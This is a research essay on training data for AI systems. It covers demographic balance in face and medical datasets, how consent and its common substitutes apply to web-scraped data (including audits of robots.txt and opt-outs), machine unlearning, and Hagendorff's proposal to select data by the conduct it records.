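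In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tested programs that generate new pictures of a given person. How well the programs preserved the person's face varied substantially between demographic groups. This is consistent with the imbalance in common face datasets but does not prove that the imbalance was the cause. The team then generated about 150,000 images of artificial people, aiming for equal numbers by race, age and gender. Despite this aim, many of the faces were too alike for combinations of race and age that were rare in the real photographs on which the generator was based, and the team had to filter them.

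Earlier results on balancing face data are mixed. *D3G* (2025) describes how FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, gender and age, improved classification of these attributes, even on new collections with more non-White faces. But *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) cites research on face recognition in which balancing the number of people or images did not equalise accuracy. After the 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that commercial systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often, companies collected more data on the affected groups. According to Rolf and colleagues, this reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy.

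In medicine, researchers can vary each group's share of the training data while keeping much else constant. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with chosen proportions of men and women, or of younger and older patients, and tested the models on balanced data. Differences between the sexes came mainly from imbalance in the training data, and including men improved the results for men even when women were the majority. Younger patients, however, had the best results whatever the age distribution. The team also had to decide what to count, and removed almost half of about 70,000 images because these came from patients with several pictures in the archive.

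The sex ratio of the training data has a similar effect in brain imaging, where researchers model the normal range of measurements so that doctors can recognise unusual ones. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* reports that errors tended to be lower for the over-represented sex, and that the gap between the sexes grew as the ratio rose from 4:1 to 10:1.

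In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied why a group's share of the data matters for some attributes and not for others, using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each attribute, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100 percent. The X-ray model was equally accurate on old patients whether the fine-tuning data contained no old patients or only old patients. But a skin-image model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

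The model's internal representations of the groups differed, and the size of that difference helped predict whether a group would benefit from a larger share of the training data. A group's scarcity in the earlier data and its poor initial results were less reliable predictors. Alloula and colleagues measured the difference with the total variation distance, applied to patterns of internal activity instead of shares. They compared two groups of cases with the same correct label, such as men and women with the same diagnosis. They proved that if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and only the network's last layer changes, a different mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy.

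They then fine-tuned two large radiology models. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by the imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised the groups' average accuracy by two or three percentage points. This doesn't mean a model can do without a group altogether, because the models in the main experiments had already seen a random selection of cases before fine-tuning. The effects were also up to ten times larger when the researchers trained the whole network. Alloula and colleagues warn against using such results to justify spending less on data about marginalised groups.

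Older studies of chest X-rays seem to contradict each other. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models on data that was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent female, with the same number of cases of each disease for both sexes. On average over 14 diseases, results for a sex that made up only 25 percent of the data were significantly worse than with balanced data. For the other sex, balanced data did not give significantly worse results, even compared with training on that sex alone. But *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports that for collapsed lungs in one of the same X-ray collections, results were better for men regardless of the share of women in the training data. In a second collection, the trend was reversed.

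The findings are compatible, because a group's results can improve as its share of the data grows and still be worse than another group's. Its cases may be harder to diagnose, or its labels may be less accurate. In one hospital dataset described in *One Size Fits None* (2025), a model that predicted deaths did worse for Black patients, who were 9 percent of the data, than for Asian patients, who were 2 percent. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately wrong labels for one group of mammograms. Even when this group was the majority, the model found only 52 percent of its positive cases if the developers also used wrong labels to set the decision threshold, compared with 90 percent if they used correct labels to set it.

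Balancing a dataset can make a model worse. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, training on equal numbers of men and women lowered accuracy from 84 to 76 percent in a small heart failure dataset, but raised it from 86 to 88 percent in one on coronary artery disease. The effect also depends on the type of model. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) reports that the sex ratio had no significant effect on a simple model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, but some effect on a neural network.

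A developer of a medical system therefore has to check more than the shares of men and women. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* offers a checklist of 15 dimensions based on 62 studies, with three of the dimensions under representativeness. Variety means a sufficient range of patients, hospitals and equipment. Depth of data covers the dataset's size, its level of detail and the variety within each subgroup, such as whether every age group includes all possible diagnoses. Target class balance concerns how often each answer the model has to learn appears in the data, and developers may deliberately give a rare disease a larger share of cases than it has in the population.

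A dataset could do well on all three dimensions without matching the proportions of any population. The framework has no formulas or thresholds yet, and it applies only when developers know what the system is for. None of the dimensions covers whether patients have a say in how the system works.

### Objections to inclusion

A model trained on a representative sample of an unjust practice learns to repeat it. Chasalow and Levy discuss American life insurers in the 1880s, who charged Black customers the same rate as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers justified this with census and other data showing that Black Americans died younger, as could be expected so soon after slavery. Activists, who won anti-discrimination laws in several northern states, argued that past death rates need not continue, a point that more recent data might have settled. They also argued that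 equal treatment was a right whatever the rates were, which no sample could prove or disprove.

Oversampling a minority doesn't help when the records contain unfair decisions. If loan officers used to reject reliable applicants from that minority, more records of their decisions would only help a model imitate them more exactly. This is a good reason not to treat past decisions as the right answers, but the data should still include the minority, because proving that the loan officers were unfair requires data on the people they rejected. Some data that could show unfair treatment doesn't exist because institutions have little interest in collecting it. Chasalow and Levy give statistics on police brutality as an example.

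Collecting more data on a minority can also mean watching it more closely. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can impose surveillance on people or bypass their consent, and Chasalow and Levy add that this particularly threatens those least able to resist. A 2019 workshop on the subject was titled "Please Don't Include Us". But leaving a group out of the training data does not stop others from using the system on it. The police can use a face recognition program on a group that it recognises badly, and may then arrest the wrong person. The case for inclusion is strongest when the group itself benefits from accuracy, as with medical diagnosis, and weakest when its members would prefer that nobody used the system at all.

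Developers can sometimes avoid collecting more personal data by giving a group's existing records more weight, or by first testing whether the group's share of the data makes any difference. Artificial data reduces the need for real people's data but does not remove it. The generator for SynthFaces, for example, was trained on measurements of about 50,000 real faces.

Every count of groups also depends on contested categories. Chasalow and Levy cite a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent everyone. One delegate could stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the organisers can't decide which category matters. The choice of categories can also leave people out. Readers took *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a portrait of America, but the Lynds had left the town's Black residents out of their results.

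Broad categories can also hide differences within them. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) cites research finding that the usual coarse racial categories may understate disparities between patients. For face recognition, *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) proposes continuous labels in place of separate ethnic groups. But finer divisions soon leave too little data in each group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard needed 54 groups to combine two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of a 10,000-record dataset has only ten records. Many datasets don't record such categories at all.

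A category can be useful without being natural or permanent. If a program misses skin cancer more often on dark skin than on light skin, doctors need to know, even if nobody can say exactly where dark skin begins. Developers can make the choice of categories less arbitrary by reporting results for several sets of them and asking the people concerned which ones matter to them.

People use general-purpose models for tasks and in places that the developers never considered. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. For a chatbot, the target population could be its present users, everyone who might use it, or everyone its answers might affect. Text filters may also have removed some groups' writing before anyone compares the data with any of these populations.

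For a general-purpose model, coverage is a more realistic aim than matching proportions. The census experiment gives this some support, since the coverage samples usually worked better outside California. Developers can also state which languages, regions and groups their data includes, without claiming that it is representative in general. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend monitoring systems in use, because nobody can foresee every change in the population. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise medical records does have a target population, and it can test the model on its own patients' records, whether or not the original developers had such patients in mind.

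## Consent: what it requires and what a dataset can show

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients' records can find out whether the model works for them. It needs separate evidence to find out whether they agreed to this use of their records, as the example of the two identical X-ray files showed.

Consent is a person's informed, voluntary and revocable agreement to a particular use of their data. It is informed if the person knows what the developer will collect, why, and what the risks are. It is voluntary if they could have refused without penalty, so a patient who must sign a research form to get treatment has not consented to the research. It is specific to a use, so agreeing to an X-ray for a diagnosis does not cover training a model on the image. It is revocable if the person can later change their mind and the developer must then stop using the data.

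Documentation guidance from the Partnership on AI suggests several questions for developers, including whether people can reasonably understand the downstream uses of their data. A patient can understand "a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays", but someone whose blog becomes training data for a chatbot cannot know what people will use the chatbot for, and neither can its developer. The guidance uses Nancy Kim's term "consentability", which covers both whether valid consent to an act is possible and whether the act is legal. If people had to approve each specific later use, training a general-purpose model would not be consentable. They can still agree to the training itself, provided they understand that the model's uses are open-ended.

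### What consent is often confused with

Public availability is the most common substitute for consent. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe a training dataset containing a photo whose caption named a high school student at a queer event. The student had submitted the photo for a news article, which is not the same as agreeing to its use in training an image model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even when it is public, whereas California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

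A copyright licence is permission to copy a work. For a photograph, that permission usually comes from the photographer, so it does not show what the people in the picture agreed to. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many developers nevertheless assume a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission to reuse a work, settles privacy concerns.

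A website's terms of service may allow it to sell users' posts for training, but few users read the terms, and anyone who refuses them usually has to stop using the site. An opt-out treats silence as permission. As Hong and colleagues point out, people can opt out only if they know their data is in the dataset, and they then have to find and remove it themselves.

Data protection law may allow a use without consent. The GDPR requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, and consent is one of six. AI companies often rely instead on "legitimate interests", which involves weighing the company's interest against those of the people concerned. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that would write this basis for AI into the GDPR, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle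 its own position until February 2027. The privacy group noyb objects that the change would create "massive loopholes for AI". Whatever the outcome, a company that relies on legitimate interests can claim to act lawfully but cannot claim that people consented.

The table tests each substitute on cases in which someone other than the person concerned posted the data or controls it.

| | Group photograph | Forum post quoted by another user | Dead author | Parent's post about a child |
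|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | One person may have posted it without asking the others | The quote stays public after the writer deletes the original | Private letters may be online because an archive put them there | The parent made it public, not the child |
| Copyright licence | The photographer can grant it without asking the people pictured | The person quoting cannot license the quoted words | Heirs can grant it while the copyright lasts | The parent can license the text, including facts about the child |
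| Terms of service | Only the uploader accepted them | The writer may have accepted a different site's terms | The author may have died before the site existed | The child never accepted them |
| Opt-out | The site's owner decides for everyone pictured | An opt-out on the original site does not cover the site with the quote | The author can no longer set one | The child may not know that it exists |
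| Other lawful basis | The developer need not ask anyone pictured | The writer can object only after finding the quote | The GDPR does not cover dead people | The child's interests get extra weight, but nobody has to ask the child |

To train on a group photograph, a developer would need consent from everyone in it, or could paint over the people who did not agree. For a post that quotes another, the developer would need consent from both writers. A parent can often consent on behalf of a young child. California, for example, requires a parent's agreement before a business sells the personal information of a child under 13. But the child may object years later, and should then be able to revoke the parent's consent. An author who died without leaving instructions cannot consent, though there may be other good reasons to train on the author's books.

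### What a developer could count

A developer who keeps records can measure part of this. Suppose that in an invented dataset 90 percent of the records carry a consent record, 80 percent of those consents cover model training, and 95 percent of those that do remain in force. The share of records covered is

$$C = 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.684,$$

or about 68 percent. The average of the three percentages, 88 percent, would be misleading because a record has to pass all three checks.

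If the dataset has 100,000 records, 31,600 of them fail. For 10,000, there is no record of consent, and the developer may need to search old paperwork for one. For another 18,000, people agreed to something other than training, so the developer would have to ask them again. For the remaining 3,600, the consent has expired or the person has withdrawn it, and the developer should remove the records.

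Coverage also depends on whether we count records or people. If every record were a photograph of three people, and each person independently had a 68.4 percent chance of being covered, all three would be covered in $0.684^3$, or 32 percent, of the photographs.

The calculation cannot establish that anyone was informed or free to refuse, because a signed form is evidence only that someone signed it. An auditor could read the form, check what happened to people who refused, and ask a random sample of people who signed what they thought they had agreed to. If only three in four had understood that the data would train a model, a fairer estimate of coverage would be 51 percent.

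### Why the web has no consent records

For web data, a developer usually can't fill in even the first of these percentages. A crawler, the program that collects web pages, gets the page and sometimes a file of instructions from the site's owner, but neither includes a list of people who consented.

The people with a stake in a page are also hard to identify. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person the data is about, the owner of the copyright, the uploader and the host of the site. For a wedding picture, these could be the bride, the photographer, the photographer's employer and a hosting company. Only the host can set crawler instructions for the whole site, and the bride may not know the picture is online. Other sites may copy it, and their hosts write their own instructions.

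No one knows how many people a web dataset concerns, so a consent rate per person cannot be calculated. One page may mention dozens of people, and the same person may appear on thousands of pages under several names. Software is of limited help in counting them. In a sample of 12.8 million captioned images, the tool that Hong and colleagues used detected names 1.3 million times in the captions and 3.3 million times in text within the images, but many of its detections were false.

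### What audits have found

Auditors have therefore examined what they can observe, such as licences, site restrictions and the presence of personal data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections for fine-tuning language models, with legal and AI experts guiding the annotation. It reported that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70 percent of licences and had error rates above 50 percent. Consent records are unlikely to be more complete or accurate, since one licence can cover a whole dataset but consent has to come from each person.

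A year later, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 of the web domains behind three large text corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the team collected monthly copies of the terms of service and the robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. A site's owner uses robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit which pages. Reputable crawlers usually obey it, but it is not legally enforceable.

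The team counted text as restricted if its site completely blocked any of a group of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. Such blocks covered about 1 percent of the text in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. For the largest domains, the share rose in a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for about 45 percent of C4.

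Sites' terms of service and robots.txt files often contradicted each other. Some sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, so a crawler would have met no obstacle. Others blocked only some companies' crawlers. Among the largest domains in C4, sites with 25.9 percent of the text restricted OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with only 4.1 percent restricted Meta's, perhaps because site owners had not heard of Meta's. About 4.5 percent of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not the crawler it uses.

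These figures are an incomplete measure of refusal. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent, and we cannot conclude that the owners of the remaining text agreed to its use. The restrictions also came late, since C4 consists of pages crawled in April 2019, before most site owners had any reason to think about AI training.

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. Users had downloaded it and its smaller versions more than two million times. In April 2025, the team downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the dataset, extracted the text from the images, and used software to flag possible personal information. They then checked the flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

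They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, including children's. From their sample, they estimate that the full dataset has at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people with a public online presence. They also found 142 samples that linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Of the 139 with a visible face, the dataset's automatic blurring would have missed 20. They estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million faces across the whole dataset, and users can switch it off. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection software misses a lot and the text analysis focused on English.

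None of this shows how many people objected, or would have objected if asked. Some of the names belonged to celebrities, and some people may have posted their résumés as widely as they could. But job seekers publish résumés for employers to read, and the dataset contains no record that they agreed to any other use.

### Who sets an opt-out

Even a clear refusal may not be the decision of the person it seems to come from. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. To find out who had written the sites' files, Lawenda then compared them with templates from web platforms.

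In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of the opt-outs came from default settings, nearly all of them on one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the opt-out appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which is consistent with a single software update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84 percent. On platforms that include an opt-out by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites had one, compared with at most 2.1 percent on platforms where owners had to switch it on.

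Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The same applies to a shop that stays open to AI crawlers because its platform has no such default, since its owner may never have considered the matter. Defaults can protect people who would not have acted themselves, but neither the opt-out nor its absence is good evidence that the owner made an informed choice.

The study also found that measuring refusal from data that crawlers have already collected gives too low a rate. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30 percent of reachable sites opted out. Among those on the list of sites known to the Common Crawl archive, the rate was 2.94 percent. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely get onto the list. An auditor who studies only sites in the archive will therefore miss many of the owners who refused by blocking its crawler.

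### Preference signals at the end of 2026

Site owners who block crawlers one by one must update robots.txt whenever a new one appears. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a common signal, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed in a draft standard. In Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but names a purpose, such as AI training, where a crawler's name would normally go. The owner can then use one rule to refuse training by every company that honours the signal.

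The draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. The four companies have promised to adopt it by 2027, and Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that this could make it a standard in practice. Cooper also points out that the draft has no equivalent setting for search, and that much of the industry's attention has moved to how models use web pages when answering questions. An IETF working group is still arguing about how to define such uses.

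The same signal will mean slightly different things at different companies. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it as a preference about training and calls the company's support voluntary. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover "grounding", in which the Gemini model bases its answers on retrieved pages. Rijo also reports that Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. An owner who used those tags and misses the news will lose their opt-out at Microsoft even though their preference hasn't changed.

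A common signal should make it much easier for site owners to refuse the use of their content as training data. It doesn't give people pictured on a site, such as a bride in a wedding photo, any way to refuse, and a site without the signal still counts as available.

### A dataset built on consent

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI set out to build an image dataset with consent from the start. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. It is for testing whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups, not for training them.

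The team worked through three data vendors, who recruited adults to submit photographs of themselves. Participants passed a short English test, because the forms were in English, and signed a consent form that explained the uses of the images and the handling of sensitive data. Each image also needed a copyright agreement. Vendors could not help participants sign up or pay them for recruiting others, in case this put pressure on anyone. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, then checked the results by hand. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and the team has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible.

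The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times the local minimum wage. This addresses the complaint that people get nothing for data taken from the web. But high pay can also make an offer hard to refuse, and most of the images came from lower-middle-income countries. The right to withdraw and keep the money reduces this problem.

A project that sets out to obtain consent can still receive faulty records. The vendors delivered 28,703 images, and the team rejected 6,868 for poor quality or failure to follow the specifications. Of the remaining 21,835, it rejected 5,855, more than a quarter, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person submitting the picture might not have been the person in it. Higher payments for groups that were hard to recruit may have encouraged this kind of fraud. The team also checked 400 randomly chosen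 participants, found pictures of 14 online, and removed those 14, which suggests that about 3.5 percent of the participants not checked this way were also suspicious.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 for each image delivered. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost roughly another $450,000. The total comes to about $74 for each image in the finished dataset, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it at least part-time. The pictures are less varied than web images, with people usually closer to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Even so, the dataset was varied enough to reveal problems that earlier tests had missed, such as face-analysis models doing badly on grey or white facial hair.

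The people who label and check data need protection as well. In its guidance, Partnership on AI asks developers to document who collected the data, in what working environment and for what pay. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues required that annotators be paid at least the local minimum wage and let them choose whether to disclose their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Longpre and colleagues paid their annotators $25 to $30 an hour. Pay figures do not show whether a worker could refuse disturbing material without losing future work, which voluntary consent requires here. An annotator's agreement to label a photograph is also no evidence that the person in it agreed.

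### Withdrawal after training

Withdrawing an image from FHIBE is fairly simple because nobody should have trained a model on it. Withdrawing an image from training data may require deleting the developer's copy, deleting other people's copies, and reversing the image's effect on models.

The developer can easily delete a record they can find, but deleting other people's copies is harder. CommonPool is a table of links, so when someone removes a picture from a website, later users can no longer download it from there. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links that Hong and colleagues tried had failed. But anyone who downloaded the picture earlier still has it. Dataset makers can also easily pass responsibility to others. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a similar dataset, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

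Deleting a record does not change the parameters of a model that has already learned from it. As *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) explains, the aim of "machine unlearning" is to find the parameters that training would have produced without the withdrawn examples. If $M$ is the set of withdrawn examples, these are

$$\theta_{\setminus M} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i \notin M} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

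the values of $\theta$ that give the lowest total loss on everything else. The direct way to find them is to train again from the beginning. For a small diagnostic model, a hospital could do this every month. For a large language model, *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining as the gold standard but too expensive to be practical.

Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to raise the loss on the withdrawn examples, usually while also training on other data to limit the damage to its other abilities. The TOFU benchmark tests such methods by fine-tuning a model on questions and answers about invented authors, making it unlearn some of them, and comparing it with a model that never received those examples. This comparison is possible because no other text mentions the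 invented authors. Real people's data is rarely so separate from the rest of the training data. After researchers tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, others found that traces remained.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that testing a model's behaviour cannot ensure that unlearned data is unrecoverable by other methods, and that mathematical guarantees weaken for models as large as LLMs. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) argues that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning. Even full retraining may not remove the information if similar or repeated text stays in the data. For example, if a forum user withdraws a post but another user's quote of it remains, the retrained model can still learn what the post said.

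Anyone reporting a coverage figure should state whether it describes the current dataset or the data used to train a particular model. In the invented dataset, deleting the 3,600 records with lapsed consent would raise coverage from 68.4 to 71 percent, but a model trained before the deletion would not change. People should know this before they consent to the use of their data, because a promise to delete the data may sound like a promise to remove its effect on the model.

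### Can consent work at scale?

The first practical objection to requiring consent is cost. At FHIBE's collection cost of $10.75 an image, 12.8 billion images would cost about $138 billion. Many of the people in them cannot be traced, and some are dead. Even asking everyone might not help much. Hong and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that people already face too many privacy notices to make informed choices, and that companies can infer facts that nobody disclosed.

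There is also a case for open access. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated collection of public information as a central benefit of an open internet. Longpre and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to restrictions, found that site owners trying to keep out AI companies also block non-profit archives that academic researchers rely on. They expect that if many sites refuse collection, corpora will contain less news and forum text and more text from organisations and online shops.

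One reply is collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for many copyright owners and shares out the fees, as in music, so that a few negotiations replace millions. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes another way to connect permission with payment, using machine-readable terms, because robots.txt can express a preference but was not designed for licensing. Both are most useful to people who own what they publish. A newspaper, for example, could earn money this way from an article about the student at the queer event without the student having any say.

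A data trust could also represent the student. Its trustees would have a duty to act in the interests of the people whose data they manage. They could approve particular uses, check that developers keep to them and handle withdrawals in one place. Members would still be delegating their decisions, as the shop owners on Shoptet do, even though the trustees would have a duty to them. Trustees would have to let members refuse individual uses, and they could not consent for people who never joined.

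Developers can also make it easier to ask everyone for consent by collecting less data. A hospital building a model to detect pneumonia, for example, can ask 10,000 patients for consent. Nobody has a comparably simple solution for a general-purpose language model. A corpus of openly licensed text would respect copyright owners' wishes, but it would still describe people who had not agreed to be included, and it might leave out communities that publish little under such licences.

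The argument from scale is a good reason to doubt that individual consent can be the only acceptable basis for training, but it does little to justify counting public pages, licences or missing opt-outs as consent. A developer who believes that a model's benefits justify using people's data without asking them can defend that view openly and report consent coverage as unknown.

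## Selecting data by the conduct it records

A dataset can record bad conduct even if everyone in it has agreed to its use. Hagendorff first proposed a way to deal with such conduct in a 2020 preprint, and he revised the proposal for a journal in 2021.

### The argument

Hagendorff's reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained on records of human behaviour tends to reproduce features of that behaviour.
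2. People's traits and circumstances, such as their education, income and personality, affect the behaviour they leave online.
3. For a given task, some behaviour is ethically better than other behaviour.
4. Software can infer people's traits from their digital traces.
5. Developers should therefore train on data from the people who are most competent or "morally versed" for the task, and not on data from everyone.

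He describes this as a move from $n = \text{all}$, the big data practice of using all available data, to $n = X$, where $X$ is a subset of that data.

The first premise is sound if "tends to" is read as describing a tendency and not a rule, since fine-tuning on harmful advice can change a model's conduct well beyond the subject of the advice. For the second, Hagendorff cites research on digital inequality. For example, people of higher social status read more political, economic and health news online and spend less time on chat platforms. He adds that people largely inherit their social position and that injustice can affect it.

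Hagendorff's third premise is harder to defend as he states it. He argues that psychology has a tacit consensus about which end of each personality scale is better, and calls the better ends "attraction poles". In the widely used five-factor model, these are greater openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. But a quiet person is not ethically worse than a sociable one. People can agree much more easily that braking in time is better than braking late.

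Hagendorff says the proposal fills a gap because existing measures of data quality are "solely" technical. This overstates the gap, even for 2021. His own list of technical dimensions includes objectivity, which he explains as what biases a dataset contains, and Firmani and colleagues had proposed fairness and diversity as dimensions two years earlier. But none of these dimensions assesses recorded conduct, so there was still a gap, though a narrower one than he claimed.

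Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, extend the argument by proposing to add bias to the data on purpose, in favour of conduct that is safe, healthy or considerate. Researchers who want a model to reflect the world as it should be, rather than as it is, usually try to remove bias instead. Fabi and Hagendorff cite the expert labelling of medical images as a precedent. They call their ideas tentative and leave the technical details to others.

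### Careful drivers and professional writers

Hagendorff discusses five applications, and the most persuasive is self-driving cars. Some cars record video of the road along with what their owners do, such as steering, accelerating and braking, and the owner's action becomes the label for that scene. A model trained on these pairs learns to drive like those owners.

Hagendorff uses accident research to identify safe drivers. People who cause crashes are more often young, male, aggressive, impulsive and inexperienced, and they tend to have lower incomes and poorer mental health. A company could infer many of these traits from customer records, data bought from brokers, and sensors that register pedal pressure, posture, head movements, speaker volume and verbal outbursts. It would then exclude or downgrade the data of risky drivers. The remaining data would come from experienced drivers who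 react well, keep their distance and, in Hagendorff's words, "tend to be female".

In the language example, the aim is a chatbot that writes well and does not insult or discriminate. Hagendorff expects text by lay people to contain more spelling mistakes, slang, invective and strong biases than text by journalists, authors and scientists. He would favour writing that has passed through publishers, peer reviewers or media agencies, or whose authors have strong language skills. Possible signs of quality include an author's education, occupation and intelligence, how often they press the backspace key, and how long they wait between writing and posting. He allows that everyday writing may suit a chatbot that should sound natural.

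In the other examples, a search engine would learn less from the clicks of people who make many typing errors, visit poor websites or search for extremist terms. A social media feed would learn from slow, deliberate reactions and from educated users with moderate views. An online shop would base its recommendations on customers who care about their health and the environment.

### Seven objections

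Hagendorff answers seven objections, four of them fairly briefly. One is that nobody should rank human behaviour. He replies that ethics always involves judging it, and that marketers already rank customers for worse reasons. Another is that users would not know about the selection, and he replies that companies can publish their criteria. The third is that software often misjudges people, which he says matters little when developers select data in bulk, unless most of the judgements are wrong. That holds for random errors, but if the software regularly misreads one dialect or one group's gestures, even a modest overall error rate could remove most of that group's data. The fourth is that companies will not give up profit for better recommendations. He concedes that this is difficult where only money counts, but denies that profit justifies harm.

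Paternalism is a more serious objection, because a few people would decide for everyone else whose conduct is good enough. Hagendorff replies that the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, and that developers already build values into products without asking users, so they may as well choose the values carefully. The second point is a good answer to anyone who thinks that using all the data would be neutral, but it does not establish that developers have the authority to choose. The question of authority matters little for driving, since hardly anyone wants a car that tailgates, but it matters a great deal for a news feed that learns mainly from political moderates, because people with other views have not agreed that their views are a defect in the data. In the 2021 version Hagendorff adds that a broad coalition of experts and stakeholders should make such decisions, which helps,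 although he does not explain how the coalition would settle a disagreement.

In the preprint, Hagendorff writes that the charge that his approach goes together with privacy violations "is true and cannot be disagreed with". He responds that the tracking already exists and could serve better ends, but calls this a "weak excuse". The journal version drops the concession and relies more on anonymisation, including differential privacy.

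The preprint was more accurate, because a company must work out that a driver is impulsive before it can exclude that driver's data. The profiling therefore comes before any anonymisation. Differential privacy protects people in published results, but it does not prevent the company from inferring someone's mental health. Hagendorff counts it as an advantage that better privacy protection could give developers access to more sensitive data.

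The discrimination objection is that the method deliberately puts some people at a disadvantage. Hagendorff accepts this, and the traits he would put at a disadvantage include risky behaviour, extremism and "low education". He replies that some biases are necessary, as when a fire service requires applicants to lift heavy weights and therefore hires more men. But a fair fire service tests whether each applicant can lift the weight, rather than rejecting women because they are weaker on average. Discarding young men's records because young men crash more often would be like rejecting those women. Low education is also not misconduct, and Hagendorff himself says it may result from an injustice.

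### Whose writing the filters remove

Hagendorff's papers are conceptual and do not test what such a selection would do. However, developers of language models had already built filters that similarly favoured edited text. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI used a classifier that favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the discussion site Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Each school has a known location, so they could compare the scores with census data.

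In a regression on 968 of the schools, larger schools and those in urban, educated and wealthy areas had higher scores. Each effect was modest. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was one point higher where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, or where house prices were double. The combined effect was larger. By these estimates, a school in a wholly urban county, where 60 percent of nearby adults have degrees, would score about 11 points higher than a school of the same size and type in a wholly rural county, where 20 percent have degrees and houses cost a quarter as much. But the regression explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so location is a poor guide to any one school's score.

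The subject of an article mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points.

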